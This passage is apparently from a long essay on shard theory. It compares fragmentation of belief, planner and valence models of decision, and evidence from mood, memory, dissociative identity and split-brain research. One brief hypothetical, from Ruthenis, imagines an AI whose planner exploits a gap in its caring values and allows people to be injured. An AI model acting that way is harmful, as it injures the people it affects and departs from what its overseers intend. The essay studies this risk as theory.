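| A colleague asks whether doughnuts make him sleepy | Doughnuts make him sleepy | He says yes |

His stored facts and desires are the same in every row. He acts differently only because the information available for use differs.

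Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the idea into a decision theory. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a situation that calls for a choice. A credence function assigns a probability to each way the world might be. If *P*<sub>c</sub> is the function for situation *c*, and *U(a, w)* is how much the person values the result of action *a* when the world is *w*, the rational action is the one that maximises

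Σ<sub>w</sub> *P*<sub>c</sub>*(w) U(a, w)*.

On this view, the situation affects the probabilities but not the utilities. In shard theory, the situation can affect the bids instead. The man would then know that the doughnut will make him sleepy, but his shard for staying awake would be inactive.

New information is only a rough test here, as it was with the baby's look behind her. If someone reminds him at the box that the doughnut will make him sleepy and he eats it anyway, missing information can't be the whole explanation. If he puts it back, either explanation could be right.

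An access table with a separate row for every slightly different occasion could fit any behaviour, but it would only list what the person does. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows broad enough to describe someone systematically. Egan also wants a limit on fragment models, so that some pattern of behaviour would make it wrong to attribute beliefs to a person. Aaron Norby goes further in *Against fragmentation*, arguing that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not refer to anything psychological. The same worry applies to shards, since anyone free to invent a new shard with its own beliefs for each puzzling action could explain every action.

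### One model partly read, or several models?

Elga and Rayo's tables don't settle whether Sotala or Turner is right. Elga and Rayo say that the tables are neutral about how a mind is built and that different rows need not correspond to different modules. Lewis also left the matter open. He thought that something about how his beliefs were stored or how he used them kept them from all appearing at once.

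In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue, largely from experiments on memory and attitudes, that the mind stores information in distinct data structures that it can access independently. Each structure is internally consistent, but it can contradict another or duplicate part of it, and people normally update one at a time. Yet they see no important difference between two databases that a mind can access only one at a time and one database of which it can access only half. On the question of what evidence could distinguish poor organisation from poor searching, they have "absolutely no idea of how to go about addressing it".

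*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations for why people fail to use what they know. Their beliefs may be divided, or they may be limited in how they process what they have stored. In 2026, Wolfgang Schwarz found fragment models promising but called the idea of separately stored fragments a crude simplification.

Sotala's argument starts from selective recall, but a mind that consults only part of a single world model at a time would explain selective recall at least as well as a mind with several models. Suppose a woman has memories of ten evenings with a friend, six good and four bad. When she is upset, she recalls all four bad evenings and two of the good ones, so it seems to her that only a third went well. When she is cheerful, she recalls all six good evenings and one bad one, so it seems to her that six in seven went well. She reaches opposite conclusions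 about the friendship, although her memories are consistent and all belong to one store.

The two readings predict different responses when someone reminds the woman of a particular pleasant evening. If she has one store and reads only part of it, a good cue should bring back the evening even while she is upset, and she should be able to use the memory at once in her planning. If her upset state has its own store, the cue should do little until her mood changes. But a cue can also change her mood or activate another shard, so quick recall wouldn't rule out separate stores. Continued failure to recall the evening despite good cues would be more informative.

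More time might also narrow the gap between the woman's upset and cheerful judgements. If memories can only use a few channels in turn, as Shadlen and Shohamy propose, a longer decision should draw on more of them. If shards had private models, we wouldn't expect the gap to narrow unless thinking for longer also activated other shards.

Corrections give a sharper test. Suppose she learns while cheerful that one of the bad evenings went badly because her friend was ill. If she has a single record of that evening, the correction changes what she will remember in any mood. If her upset state has its own copy, she may still blame her friend when upset, even though she accepts the explanation at other times. Confident contradictions also give a sharper test. A failure to recall can explain why Jack has no answer, but it can't easily explain a witness described by Elga and Rayo, who confidently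 picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. She seems to have two conflicting records of the same face.

Even this evidence would rule out only a single store with one record of each fact and no contradictions. A single store that allows contradictions could contain both the old record and the corrected one, with her mood determining which she retrieves. If we allow for such a store, Bendaña and Mandelbaum seem right that behaviour gives us little reason to prefer one description to the other.

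For shard theory, though, it matters more whether each value has its own beliefs. Lewis's fragments divide by situation instead. If he wanted both to get a coffee and to visit a friend while walking along Nassau Street, he would presumably have used the same map for both. Shards that bid against each other could therefore still respond to the same forecast at any given moment, as Pope and Turner's account suggests, even if that forecast changed when he boarded the train.

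People can also use two sets of beliefs at once. Egan describes Ron, a chess player adapted from an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who plays expertly while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice. But Ron's beliefs divide between playing and explaining. If he wanted to win a prize and to impress the room, both desires would rely on the same sound beliefs about chess. For values to have private world models, which Turner doubted, two values would have to rely on different beliefs about what a move will lead to, in the same situation and for the same task.

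## The view that one planner or one overall evaluation decides

Even if all shards share their beliefs, something has to turn their bids into one course of action. Pope and Turner leave this to the planner and say little about how the planner does it. Thane Ruthenis and Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who models the brain, think this stage explains more of what people do than the bids do. Ruthenis infers a planner with an aim of its own. Byrnes proposes a single signal that keeps or discards each thought.

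### Sudden changes of conduct

Ruthenis accepts most of shard theory but thinks it implies that people are more rigid than they are. If behavior depends directly on a person's shards, a large change in behavior requires a large change in the shards. A new shard should have very little influence compared with shards that have been growing since childhood. Yet people sometimes change their behavior almost at once in response to an argument or a threat.

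For example, someone who has always given to their local community stops after reading about utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Any utilitarian shard would be too new to outweigh the old habit. Someone else gives up pork after reading a convincing proof that pigs are sentient. A third person, trapped in a surveillance state, works out which values the authorities want to see and displays only those. Ruthenis thinks that in such cases people arrive at a new policy by deliberating and put it into effect, bypassing the negotiation among shards.

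He doesn't regard the examples as decisive. A strong enough trigger, such as love for a child, can still break through the prisoner's pretence.

Bids alone can also explain the pork example. The person already has a strong aversion to killing creatures that can suffer, but their world model does not at first connect this with pork. Once it does, the aversion bids against eating pork, so the change does not require a new shard that outbids an old one. If shards share a world model, one new fact can change the forecast for all of them. Similarly, the prisoner's concern for their own life bids against open dissent once the world model predicts arrest. The charity example is harder to explain this way because utilitarianism is not a fact that changes a forecast, though an older concern for people who suffer could strengthen it.

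Ruthenis also points out that people can imagine responding to almost any event in almost any way. The prisoner can fake values that none of their shards favour, and nobody has a separate shard for every possible pretence. This seems right, but shard theory already includes a planner that could construct the pretence. The example shows that the planner is flexible, but a flexible planner need not have an aim of its own.

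One critic also objected that shard theory doesn't naturally predict that people want their decisions to be consistent, and so try to settle on a career or a spouse and stick with the choice. Pope and Turner's example of a baby who dithers between two rooms suggests a partial answer. Dithering brings fewer rewards, so learning should discourage it. This is a better explanation of why people complete plans than of why they want their lives as a whole to make sense.

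### A planner that serves the shards

Ruthenis's planner looks for plans that satisfy the weighted sum of the shards' preferences, but he is undecided about what the planner consists of. It might be separate from the shards, as the world model is. It would then propose a plan one step at a time, and the shards would vote on the future that each step led to. Each rejection would make the planner less likely to propose that kind of step, until it produced acceptable plans without negotiation. Alternatively, the planner might be a bloc of advanced shards that specialise in planning. These shards would consult the person's model of their own mind and look for a plan that satisfied as many shards as possible. Ruthenis also allows for something in between, in which the most advanced shards can agree on a common policy and follow it whenever they are in control.

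A planner of this kind could take account of shards that are inactive at the moment. Write *b*<sub>i</sub>*(c, p)* for the push that shard *i* gives to plan *p* in context *c*. The simplest form of bidding favours the plan with the highest total

Σ<sub>i</sub> *b*<sub>i</sub>*(c, p)*,

to which an inactive shard contributes nothing. Ruthenis's planner would maximise something more like

Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>*(p)*,

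where *v*<sub>i</sub>*(p)* is how well the plan satisfies shard *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that shard's weight. The present context no longer appears in the formula. Suppose that a doughnut-shard pushes for eating a doughnut with a strength of 3. The health-shard would push against it with a strength of 5, but nothing near the box activates it. The bids total 3, so the person eats the doughnut. A planner that counted both shards at these strengths would get −2, and the person would walk past.

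Ruthenis's account therefore predicts that people can act on a value that nothing around them has activated, if the planner is engaged. But he thinks people often act on autopilot, without engaging the planner, and that a strong shard can overrule it. He suggests that if the planner is itself a shard, willpower may be the resources it can use to overrule other shards.

A defender of bidding could reply that stopping to plan changes the context, because thinking about the afternoon activates the health-shard, which then bids as usual. If planning always did this, the two formulas would usually favour the same plan and differ only in description. The accounts would differ in substance if people, when planning, reliably took a value into account without feeling any pull from it.

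Ruthenis emphasises a further difficulty with the weighted sum, which is that many shards have no preferences to add up. A grabbing reflex doesn't rank outcomes, and other shards apply only to the situations in which they formed. The planner must therefore interpret these shards as goals. This can be easy, as when someone who likes winning plays chess and the planner turns "win" into "checkmate the opponent's king".

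Someone who feels intense fear whenever they see a spider can interpret the same fear in two ways. They can treat it as an unwanted reflex and try to remove it, perhaps through therapy, or as a dislike of spiders that they should honour like any other preference, by keeping spiders out of the house. Similarly, a person brought up to follow certain moral rules can treat them as binding in themselves or as useful ways of making people happy.

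The planner reaches its interpretations by reasoning, so bad reasoning can mislead it. Ruthenis thinks this is why people adopt neat but flawed ideologies, or are mistaken about what they want. Bidding doesn't obviously predict such errors. It can still explain why a person whose other shards favour camping might want to get rid of the fear. But those shards would be responding to the trouble the fear causes, whereas the person Ruthenis describes is asking whether the fear is one of their values at all.

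### Turner's replies to Ruthenis

Turner thought Ruthenis was asking real questions but disagreed with several of his answers. He thought general planning probably grew out of the heuristics that use it. It would be wasteful for five heuristics each to work out, in slightly different ways, whether the other side of the room is reachable. If they share the calculation, they have the beginnings of a general planner. Turner saw no reason for the heuristics to then lose control of that planner, or for the planner to be in charge of examining a person's motives when generalised shards could direct that too. Ruthenis agreed that planning may well have started this way, but he had wanted to show that the later steps would follow however it started.

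In a January 2023 essay, another writer rejected the assumption that general planning grows out of simpler heuristics, arguing that people learn planning from others as a set of separate habits. Someone leaving school compares colleges because that is what people normally do, not because a general planner has worked backwards from their long-term goals. On this view, an argument that changes a person's conduct may simply have moved them from one learned role to another. The writer relied mostly on introspection, which is weak evidence about how a skill develops.

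Turner and Ruthenis disagreed more sharply about where interpretation leads. Ruthenis thinks people interpret their goals as well as their reflexes. Someone who avoids ambushes and flees from fights they can't win may conclude that they want to avoid death. They may then combine this with wanting their loved ones to be happy and arrive at something like human prosperity as a goal. Ruthenis expects this to continue until a single goal covers everything. He argues that training pushes minds in this direction, because a mind that directly pursued what its reward measured could devise new heuristics when unfamiliar surroundings made the old ones useless.

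Turner asked what this would mean for a network with a diamond-shard and an ice-cream-shard. Ruthenis answered that the two might never merge. The agent would work out how it was willing to trade diamonds against ice cream and then pursue the weighted sum of the two. But Turner sees a utility function as more like a "contextual yardstick" for making trade-offs than a target that an agent pursues everywhere. An agent can know how much ice cream it would give up for a diamond without trying to get as much of both as possible.

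Ruthenis granted that an ice-cream-shard might stop responding after 1,000 ice creams, and that an agent might accept the first plan that seemed good enough. But he added that a very capable agent could find extremely good plans with hardly any effort, so its first acceptable plan might be close to the best one.

Elsewhere, Turner accepted that many minds made of shards would end up choosing as expected-utility maximisers do, but he called this a somewhat mild statement. That seems right, because some utility function will fit any agent's choices if they are consistent enough, whether or not the agent has compiled its values into a single goal.

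Ruthenis also imagined an AI with a strong shard for caring about people that doesn't respond when someone loses a thumb, and a weaker shard that favors such injuries. He expected the planner to exploit this gap and choose a policy that allowed them. But simple bidding gives the same result, because the caring-shard doesn't bid against the injury. The planner makes a difference only in his further suggestion that the AI might work out a way to merge its values and act on the result even though the caring-shard bids against it.

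Ruthenis and Turner also disagreed about how much careful planning people do. Ruthenis said that people track consequences in detail when making life-or-death decisions. Turner replied that people in such situations panic all the time, and Ruthenis said he had meant decisions made without time pressure. That restriction is reasonable, but it still leaves shards to settle many important decisions that people make under time pressure.

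### Byrnes's account of a decision

One of shard theory's two main authors has said that the theory inherits an enormous amount from Byrnes's picture of the brain, and that he knew of no neuroscience on which he and Byrnes disagreed. Byrnes nevertheless describes the steps of a decision without any voters in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety 6: Big Picture of Motivation*, which he first published in March 2022 and last revised in June 2026.

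Suppose the office worker sees the doughnuts again. His thought generator, which corresponds roughly to the cortex, settles on one thought, such as "I'm going to eat that doughnut". The thought generator includes his world model, which limits what he can think. Someone at a desk in Boston can't think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, though they can imagine it.

Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, then respond to the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each predicts one signal from the brain's inborn circuits, such as a sweet taste or crying. Together their outputs form a scorecard. The inborn circuits have no concept of a doughnut, but they can use a prediction of sweetness.

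These circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, combine the scorecard with information about hunger, pain and other bodily states into a single overall value, which Byrnes calls valence. If valence is very positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and the man may reach for the doughnut. If it is very negative, his brain discards the thought and generates another. Over time the assessors learn to predict better, and the generator learns to produce thoughts with more positive valence.

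Valence is often a learned guess. One of the assessors estimates a thought's valence from past experience, and the inborn circuits can either use this estimate or override it.

In this account, people compare plans mostly by thinking of one after another. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and if the café seems worse, the thought of the gym usually returns. Byrnes argues that they can't hold both thoughts at once, because each would require a different pattern of activity in the same neurons. He also cites a 2007 study in which Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found that the rats imagined the two routes one after the other. This is good evidence for comparison in sequence, but it doesn't show that one signal evaluates both routes.

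Byrnes leaves some room for competition too. He endorses, as part of his model, Stephan Guyenet's description of how lampreys choose what to do. Different regions of the lamprey's equivalent of the cortex handle different actions, such as fleeing from predators or anchoring to a rock. In a process very close to bidding, each region constantly sends signals to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, which blocks the region's action unless its signal is strong enough. Byrnes thinks something similar happens while the thought generator settles on a thought, so bids could influence which thought comes up, and valence could then determine whether it stays.

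### Different thoughts instead of different voters

Byrnes's *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) applies the model to mixed feelings. Someone thinks "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution", and the thought appeals to them. Then they think "I'll go to the loud, cold, smelly gym", and it doesn't. Valence belongs to each thought about going to the gym, rather than to going itself. A shard theorist would describe a resolution-shard and a comfort-shard bidding against each other. For Byrnes, one evaluator gives different results because the person is attending to different things.

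*[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, also from 2023, gives the same account of a smoker who wants to quit. Thinking about how a cigarette will feel has positive valence, so they smoke, but if they picture themselves from the outside, as someone giving in to an addiction, the valence is negative and they don't. Both kinds of thought will probably occur to them at different times, and the strength of each valence helps determine what they do.

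How far this differs from bidding depends on how the brain calculates valence. As a simple model, Byrnes suggests that it is roughly additive over the parts of a thought. The thought of a teddy bear on one's bed draws on the valence of that bear, of teddy bears in general and of fuzzy things, with weights that depend on how one is thinking about it. If part *k* has valence *v*<sub>k</sub> and weight *a*<sub>k</sub>, the valence of the whole thought is about

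Σ<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub> *v*<sub>k</sub>.

This has much the same form as a sum of bids. "The concept of juice raises the valence of plans that contain it" and "the juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice" could describe the same process. Byrnes warns that although valence is a single signal, systems all over the brain contribute to it. A shard theorist could take valence to be where the bids are combined.

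The two descriptions lead to different accounts of people who resist their own urges. Byrnes's example is a hunger striker, whose desires for food and freedom he thinks both ultimately come from inborn drives. Many people would instead call the desire for food a mere urge and attribute the desire for freedom to reason or the striker's best self. Byrnes also rejects the idea that the learned and inborn parts of the brain are two agents in competition, comparing them to "two interconnected gears in a single machine".

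If the hunger striker ties their own hands or makes a public commitment, they will almost certainly do it for freedom, not food. Byrnes's explanation is that such plans require people to think about themselves, which brings to mind how they would look to others and engages pride and other social instincts. This predicts that people will mostly use self-control to support desires they are proud of. Ruthenis's planner should also serve hunger, in proportion to its weight, and simple bidding makes no particular prediction.

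### What a single signal would add

In Byrnes's model, inborn circuits can change what an animal wants without any new learning. In what he calls the Dead Sea Salt Experiment, the animal has learned to expect something bad. But it is short of salt, and another assessor predicts a salty taste, so the inborn circuits override the learned guess and make the valence positive. If the taste had only ever been unpleasant, past rewards could not have built a shard that favoured it. The animal's conduct changes suddenly, as in the cases that troubled Ruthenis, but the change requires neither an argument nor a planner. To explain it, shard theory would have to let bodily needs affect bids directly, in addition to affecting what counts as a reward.

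Byrnes's learning rule also lets valence spread from one thought to another, an effect that bidding alone gives no reason to expect. If someone keeps switching between the appealing and unappealing thoughts about the gym, Byrnes expects the valences of the two to move closer together. The resolution will motivate them a little less, and the noise and cold will put them off a little less, even if they never go.

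A single signal could also go wrong for every thought at once. Byrnes proposes that a negative shift in all valence would produce symptoms much like depression, and a positive shift symptoms much like mania. If shards bid separately, it isn't obvious why the bids for work, friends and food would all weaken together. The planner might start to require stronger bids for every plan, but then it would serve the same function as Byrnes's signal. These are hypotheses, and people with depression presumably differ from others in more than one way.

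Ordinary behaviour can't test this view much. Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does a thing they dread, something about it must have motivated them, even if only the idea of getting it over with. But his claim that the brain has one signal with the role he describes could turn out to be false.

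The idea of a common value has support outside this debate. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers says that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions, meaning those made without explicit reasoning, in humans and other animals. This is little evidence about the deliberate planning that interests Ruthenis. Carruthers also connects valence with how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, which Byrnes treats as a separate signal. For Byrnes, the thought of fetching a sweater from upstairs can have positive valence even if going upstairs is unpleasant.

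Byrnes's view of moral reasoning is another reason to doubt that people compile their values into one goal. In his account, someone working out what is right might think of a suffering child, or of what their friends would say, or that they ought to trust their instincts more. Each thought has its own valence, and some of them conflict. If the person comes to like trusting their instincts, they evaluate every later thought differently. The order of thoughts could therefore affect the conclusion, and some people might keep returning to the same thoughts without reaching one.

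### Top-down influences on learning

ErisApprentice's *Shard Theory*, which draws on psychology and neuroscience, raises a related doubt about how values form, rather than how they produce decisions. If top-down influences include expectations and explicit beliefs, learning could depend on much more than what was active shortly before a reward, making it less local than in the baby's case.

Suppose a woman eats oysters and cake at a party and is ill the next morning. A purely local rule gives her little basis for blaming either food, because hours have passed and she ate both. If a doctor tells her that the oysters were to blame, she may lose her taste for oysters but not for cake. A belief she acquired after the event has then directed what she learned from it. This might also help explain Udell's puzzle of how people recognise old mistakes without new punishment.

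Top-down learning would weaken Ruthenis's argument from sudden changes, because an argument could alter an old shard directly, without a planner having to overrule it. Top-down learning is also compatible with bidding, which concerns what shards do once they have formed. Pope and Turner could keep their local rule if the woman remembers the oysters and feels sick when she hears the diagnosis, since the memory and the feeling then occur together. They would need to add to that rule if the doctor's words put her off oysters without her recalling the taste or feeling disgust.

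## Human evidence on separate beliefs

The human evidence on separate beliefs comes from studies of how mood affects memory, how people choose between snacks, whether people with several identities really forget in one what happened in another, and what happens to the mind when surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. The researchers were not testing shard theory, so their results bear only indirectly on the dispute between Turner and Sotala. Their relevance also depends on which sense of "shared" each study tests: the same stored features, access to the same facts, the same forecast at one moment, or the lack of any private store.

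### Mood and memory

Sotala's argument began with the fact that upset people remember bad things more easily, which psychologists call mood-congruent memory. *Output order effects in autobiographical memory in old age* (2022) describes two experiments on it. Miranda and Kihlstrom found that people in a positive mood retrieved more positive memories of their own lives than people in a negative mood did. Berntsen asked people to recall the most shocking experience of their lives, after which their mood was less positive. The memories they then retrieved in response to cue words were more often negative and less often positive.

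The size of the mood-congruent effect depends on the task. Forgas's affect infusion model predicts that mood matters most when people have to generate an answer, as in free recall. *Recognition memory for pictorial material in subclinical depression* (2010) reports no such effect when people with mild depressive symptoms tried to recognise pictures they had seen. Researchers have found the effect mainly with material that people relate to themselves.

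The effect of mood on recall sometimes even reverses. *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency* (2014) describes experiments by Parrott and Sabini in which sad people recalled happier memories than happy people did. People can make themselves feel better by recalling something pleasant, such as an earlier high grade after failing an exam.

Evidence from depression mostly fits the expected pattern. *Cognitive Behavioral Performance of Untreated Depressed Patients with Mild Depressive Symptoms* (2016) cites a meta-analysis in which depressed patients remembered more negative material and less positive material than healthy volunteers. But depression may affect what people learn as well as what they retrieve. *Effects of two different emotion-inducing methods on the emotional memory* (2021) summarises an experiment in which Ridout and colleagues asked people to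 categorise emotional faces and later to recognise them. The depressed group recognised more negative faces than neutral ones, and fewer positive ones. They may simply have paid more attention to the negative faces while categorising them, which would explain the difference in what they remembered without assuming a second memory store.

Mood-congruent recall suggests that a person can't recall all their memories equally easily in every mood, which counts against the strongest kind of sharing. It is much weaker evidence that each mood has its own private store of memories. If each mood did, whatever a person learned while sad should be easier to recall when sad, even if it was a cheerful fact or a telephone number. But mood-congruent recall depends on a match between the present mood and what a memory is about. Parrott and Sabini's sad participants could also recall happy memories, which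 would be odd if those memories were in a store accessible only in a happy mood.

### Drawing on memory to make a choice

Sotala linked memories with shards using a proposal that Shadlen and Shohamy made to explain why people take longer to choose between two options they value about equally. The delay makes sense when someone judges whether a cloud of flickering dots contains more blue or more yellow, because each moment of looking provides new evidence. But someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar learns nothing new by staring at them. Shadlen and Shohamy proposed that in such choices the new evidence comes from memory, a little at a time.

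Researchers often describe both kinds of choice with a drift-diffusion model. A running total *x* starts at zero and changes according to

d*x* = *μ* d*t* + d*W*,

where *μ* is the average strength of the evidence for the better option and d*W* is random noise. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches *B* and the worse one if it reaches −*B*. In the simplest version, with fixed limits and noise of unit variance, the probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−2*μB*</sup>), and the average decision time is (*B*/*μ*) tanh(*μB*). If *B* is 1, reducing *μ* from 2 to 0.5 lowers the probability from about 98% to 73% and raises the average time from 0.48 to 0.92. So weaker evidence makes choices both slower and less consistent.

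Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, tested the role of memory in two experiments. In the brain-imaging experiment, 30 healthy young adults first took part in an auction that measured how much they valued each of a set of familiar foods. They then chose between 150 pairs of these foods. They also judged the colour of flickering dots on 210 trials.

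Activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory, increased with decision time, more so for foods than for dots. The effect appeared in parts of the hippocampus that were also active when participants recognised objects they had seen two days earlier. It remained when the researchers controlled for how close the two foods were in value, so it did not merely reflect the difficulty of the choice.

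The other experiment compared six people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue with 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal ability. The groups did about equally well with the dots. With the foods, the amnesic patients took almost twice as long, and their choices matched their own earlier valuations less closely. They still tended to choose the food they had valued more, so they hadn't forgotten what they liked. Bakkour and colleagues think the patients kept trying to generate evidence and mostly failed. That fits the model, though there were only six patients and their damage extended beyond the hippocampus. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the hippocampus contributed by recalling past meals, imagining future ones or comparing the two foods.

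*Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (2017) reports that patients with hippocampal damage made intransitive choices, such as preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. One possible explanation the paper offers is that the hippocampus supplies memories that other parts of the brain use to calculate value.

If many memories feed one calculation, competing desires could all respond to the same forecast, as Pope and Turner's account suggests. These experiments therefore bear most on whether desires share an active forecast. They don't show whether each desire has its own store of memories, because nobody recorded which memories people used or checked whether someone thinking about chocolate could still recall what they knew about apples. Damage to one brain region impaired food choices generally, which suggests that the choices share some retrieval machinery, though that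 machinery could still draw on separate records.

Bakkour and colleagues also doubt that people add their memories up. They think it at least as likely that each memory produces a fresh estimate of which food is better, and that the person stops when one estimate is convincing enough. A drift-diffusion model fits either process well. The second process resembles Byrnes's account, in which thoughts come one at a time and each is kept or discarded based on its valence. If people decide this way, all the active shards could share one forecast at every moment, even as that forecast changes from one second to the next. The changes might feel like two parts with different beliefs.

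### Memory between identities

Dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, is the strongest candidate for separate beliefs in one person. Patients report two or more identities, and one identity often reports no memory of what happened while another was in control. The psychiatrist David Spiegel and two colleagues argued that this amnesia implies distinct memory stores that work independently. Turner denied something close to this about shards.

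The psychologist Rafaële Huntjens has tested the idea repeatedly. In one early experiment, patients learned a list of words in one identity, switched to an identity that reported amnesia for the list, and learned a second list of different words from the same categories. They then recalled some words from the first list while in the amnesic identity. Two hours later, the amnesic identity also recognised words from that list.

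Specialists in the disorder could object that word lists are too impersonal to reveal amnesia about a person's own life. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, therefore used personal facts, such as a favourite food or the name of a best friend. The analysis included nine of the eleven women who took part. Each woman chose one identity that knew of a traumatic past and another that reported no memory of it, and both answered 20 questions about themselves.

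Two weeks later, the amnesic identity memorised three target words. She then saw words on a screen and had to press "yes" for the targets and "no" for everything else as fast as she could. The other words included facts about herself, facts about the other identity and irrelevant words. People usually take slightly longer to press "no" when they recognise a word as personal. If she had no access to the other identity's facts, she should have rejected them as quickly as the irrelevant words.

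On average, the patients took 491 milliseconds to reject their own facts, 487 to reject the other identity's facts and 462 to reject irrelevant words. They were significantly slower to reject the other identity's facts than irrelevant words (*p* = .021). For 27 healthy women, the words that stood in for the other identity's facts were irrelevant, and they rejected them about as fast as other irrelevant words, in 452 and 449 milliseconds. The patients' slower responses to the other identity's facts show that they recognised facts they said they didn't know.

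The study has two weaknesses. The patients' slower response to their own facts was meant to confirm that the test worked on them, but with nine people the difference was not significant (*p* = .10). The test also can't distinguish a patient who can't recall a fact from one who is hiding it, since 23 amateur actors pretending to have amnesia slowed down too.

Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, found that only some information passed between identities. In one study, 12 patients with dissociative identity disorder imagined themselves in a story about being at home or walking in a park, then switched identity and did the same with the other story. In another study, 14 patients carried out a different set of small tasks in each identity, such as colouring in shapes or filling cups with water. The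 researchers then tested the patients in the identity they had started in. Actors pretending to have the disorder followed the same procedure. Some healthy comparison participants received only the first set of material, and others received both. The table gives the average share of true details that each group recognised.

| Group | First story | Second story | First tasks | Second tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
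| Patients | 67% | 35% | 79% | 38% |
| Actors feigning amnesia | 83% | 1% | 92% | 3% |
| Healthy people given only the first set | 86% | 2% | 89% | 10% |
| Healthy people given both sets | 84% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

The patients recognised far more of the second identity's material than people who had never come across it, but much less than people who had experienced both sets without switching. They did worse at recalling details unaided, producing 8% of the second story and 13% of the second tasks, compared with 56% and 77% for healthy people given both sets. Some of this gap probably reflects poorer memory in general, since the patients recalled only 20% and 29% of the material from the identity they were tested in.

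Patients varied a good deal around these averages. A *Correction* by Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2026) doubled the standard deviation for the patients' recognition of the second story, from 18 to 36 percentage points, and left the average at 35%. With a spread that wide, some patients probably recognised most of the other identity's story and others almost none of it. There may therefore be no single answer that fits everyone with the diagnosis.

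In *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, Bachrach and Huntjens (2025) conclude that 20 years of objective tests have refuted the idea of compartments. In those tests, personal facts, skills and trauma-related information all passed between identities. Bachrach and Huntjens suggest that patients have an intact memory but hold beliefs that stop them from using it, such as a fear that remembering would make them lose control, much as other people sometimes avoid information they don't want. Huntjens worked on many of the studies, including the one by Marsh and colleagues, so this conclusion is not independent. The fear of remembering is also a hypothesis that the transfer of information doesn't establish by itself.

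The identity studies test access to facts, and they also come closest to testing for a private store. If the store had been sealed, the patients should have recognised about as little of the second set as people who never received it, but they recognised much more. The experiments could not exclude two stores that both recorded everything, whichever identity was in control, because none changed a fact for one identity after the other had learned it.

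An identity is also much larger than a shard, since each identity presumably wants food, company and safety. Even a complete barrier between identities would have separated one whole set of values from another, without showing that the desire for food and the desire for company have different beliefs.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the person sees on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech. In a classic demonstration, an experimenter shows the word "hot" on the patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire when asked to draw with the left hand, never combining the two words into "hot dog".

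Roger Sperry had already studied this kind of division in cats and monkeys. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) explains that his team also cut the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye supplied only one half of the brain. They trained an animal with one eye covered, then tested it with the other covered. According to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*, Sperry concluded that each half had its own perception, learning and memory.

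Split-brain patients are good evidence that one head can contain two stores of information. In their review *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note that both halves of the brain seem equally able to recognise the patient's own face. If each half has its own detector for that face, the brain sometimes learns the same feature twice, even though reusing one circuit would save connections.

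Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged the classic picture in *Split brain*, which tested two patients in whom the cut was complete. As the classic account predicts, neither could compare an object on the left with one on the right. But wherever an object appeared, both could report its location, orientation and identity well above chance, with either hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues inferred that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) again distinguished automatic processes, which are split, from conscious ones, which remain unified.

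Researchers from both sides wrote the 2020 review, and they agreed that the evidence couldn't settle whether such a patient has one mind or two. They gave three possible explanations for the unity that remains: surgery leaves deeper connections between the halves intact, each half has some control over the arm on its own side, and the halves might exchange cues through behaviour. For example, when researchers flashed a digit to the right half of one patient's brain, he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down, until he said the right number. He might have been passing information from one half to the other, or he might have already known the digit and had trouble naming it. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) argue that such cues could explain Pinto's results. If they are right, the two halves share some facts by signalling to each other rather than by drawing on a common store.

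More recent tests support the classic view. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, examined three patients with a complete cut and a fourth, BT, whose surgeon had spared about a centimetre at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate that finger with the same hand or the matching finger with the other hand. TJ, a woman with a complete cut, was right in all 26 trials with the same hand but in only 4 of 30 with the other. BT was right in all 20 trials. He also passed the tests of vision, language and copying patterns.

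The two halves of TJ's brain differed in ability as well as knowledge. She failed to copy simple patterns in coloured blocks with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly completed most of the patterns with her left hand.

Most of the other tests were very short, and the researchers stopped some early to spare the patients frustration. NR, a patient with a complete cut, named three of five objects placed in his left hand and was classed as disconnected on that task, while BT, who named four, was not. NR could also follow spoken instructions with either hand, so the division isn't equally deep in everyone. The contrast between BT and the others is still hard to dismiss, particularly for touch. Brain imaging also supports it. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*,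 found widespread coordination between the halves even in a patient with one centimetre of the corpus callosum left, but extensive disruption after a complete cut.

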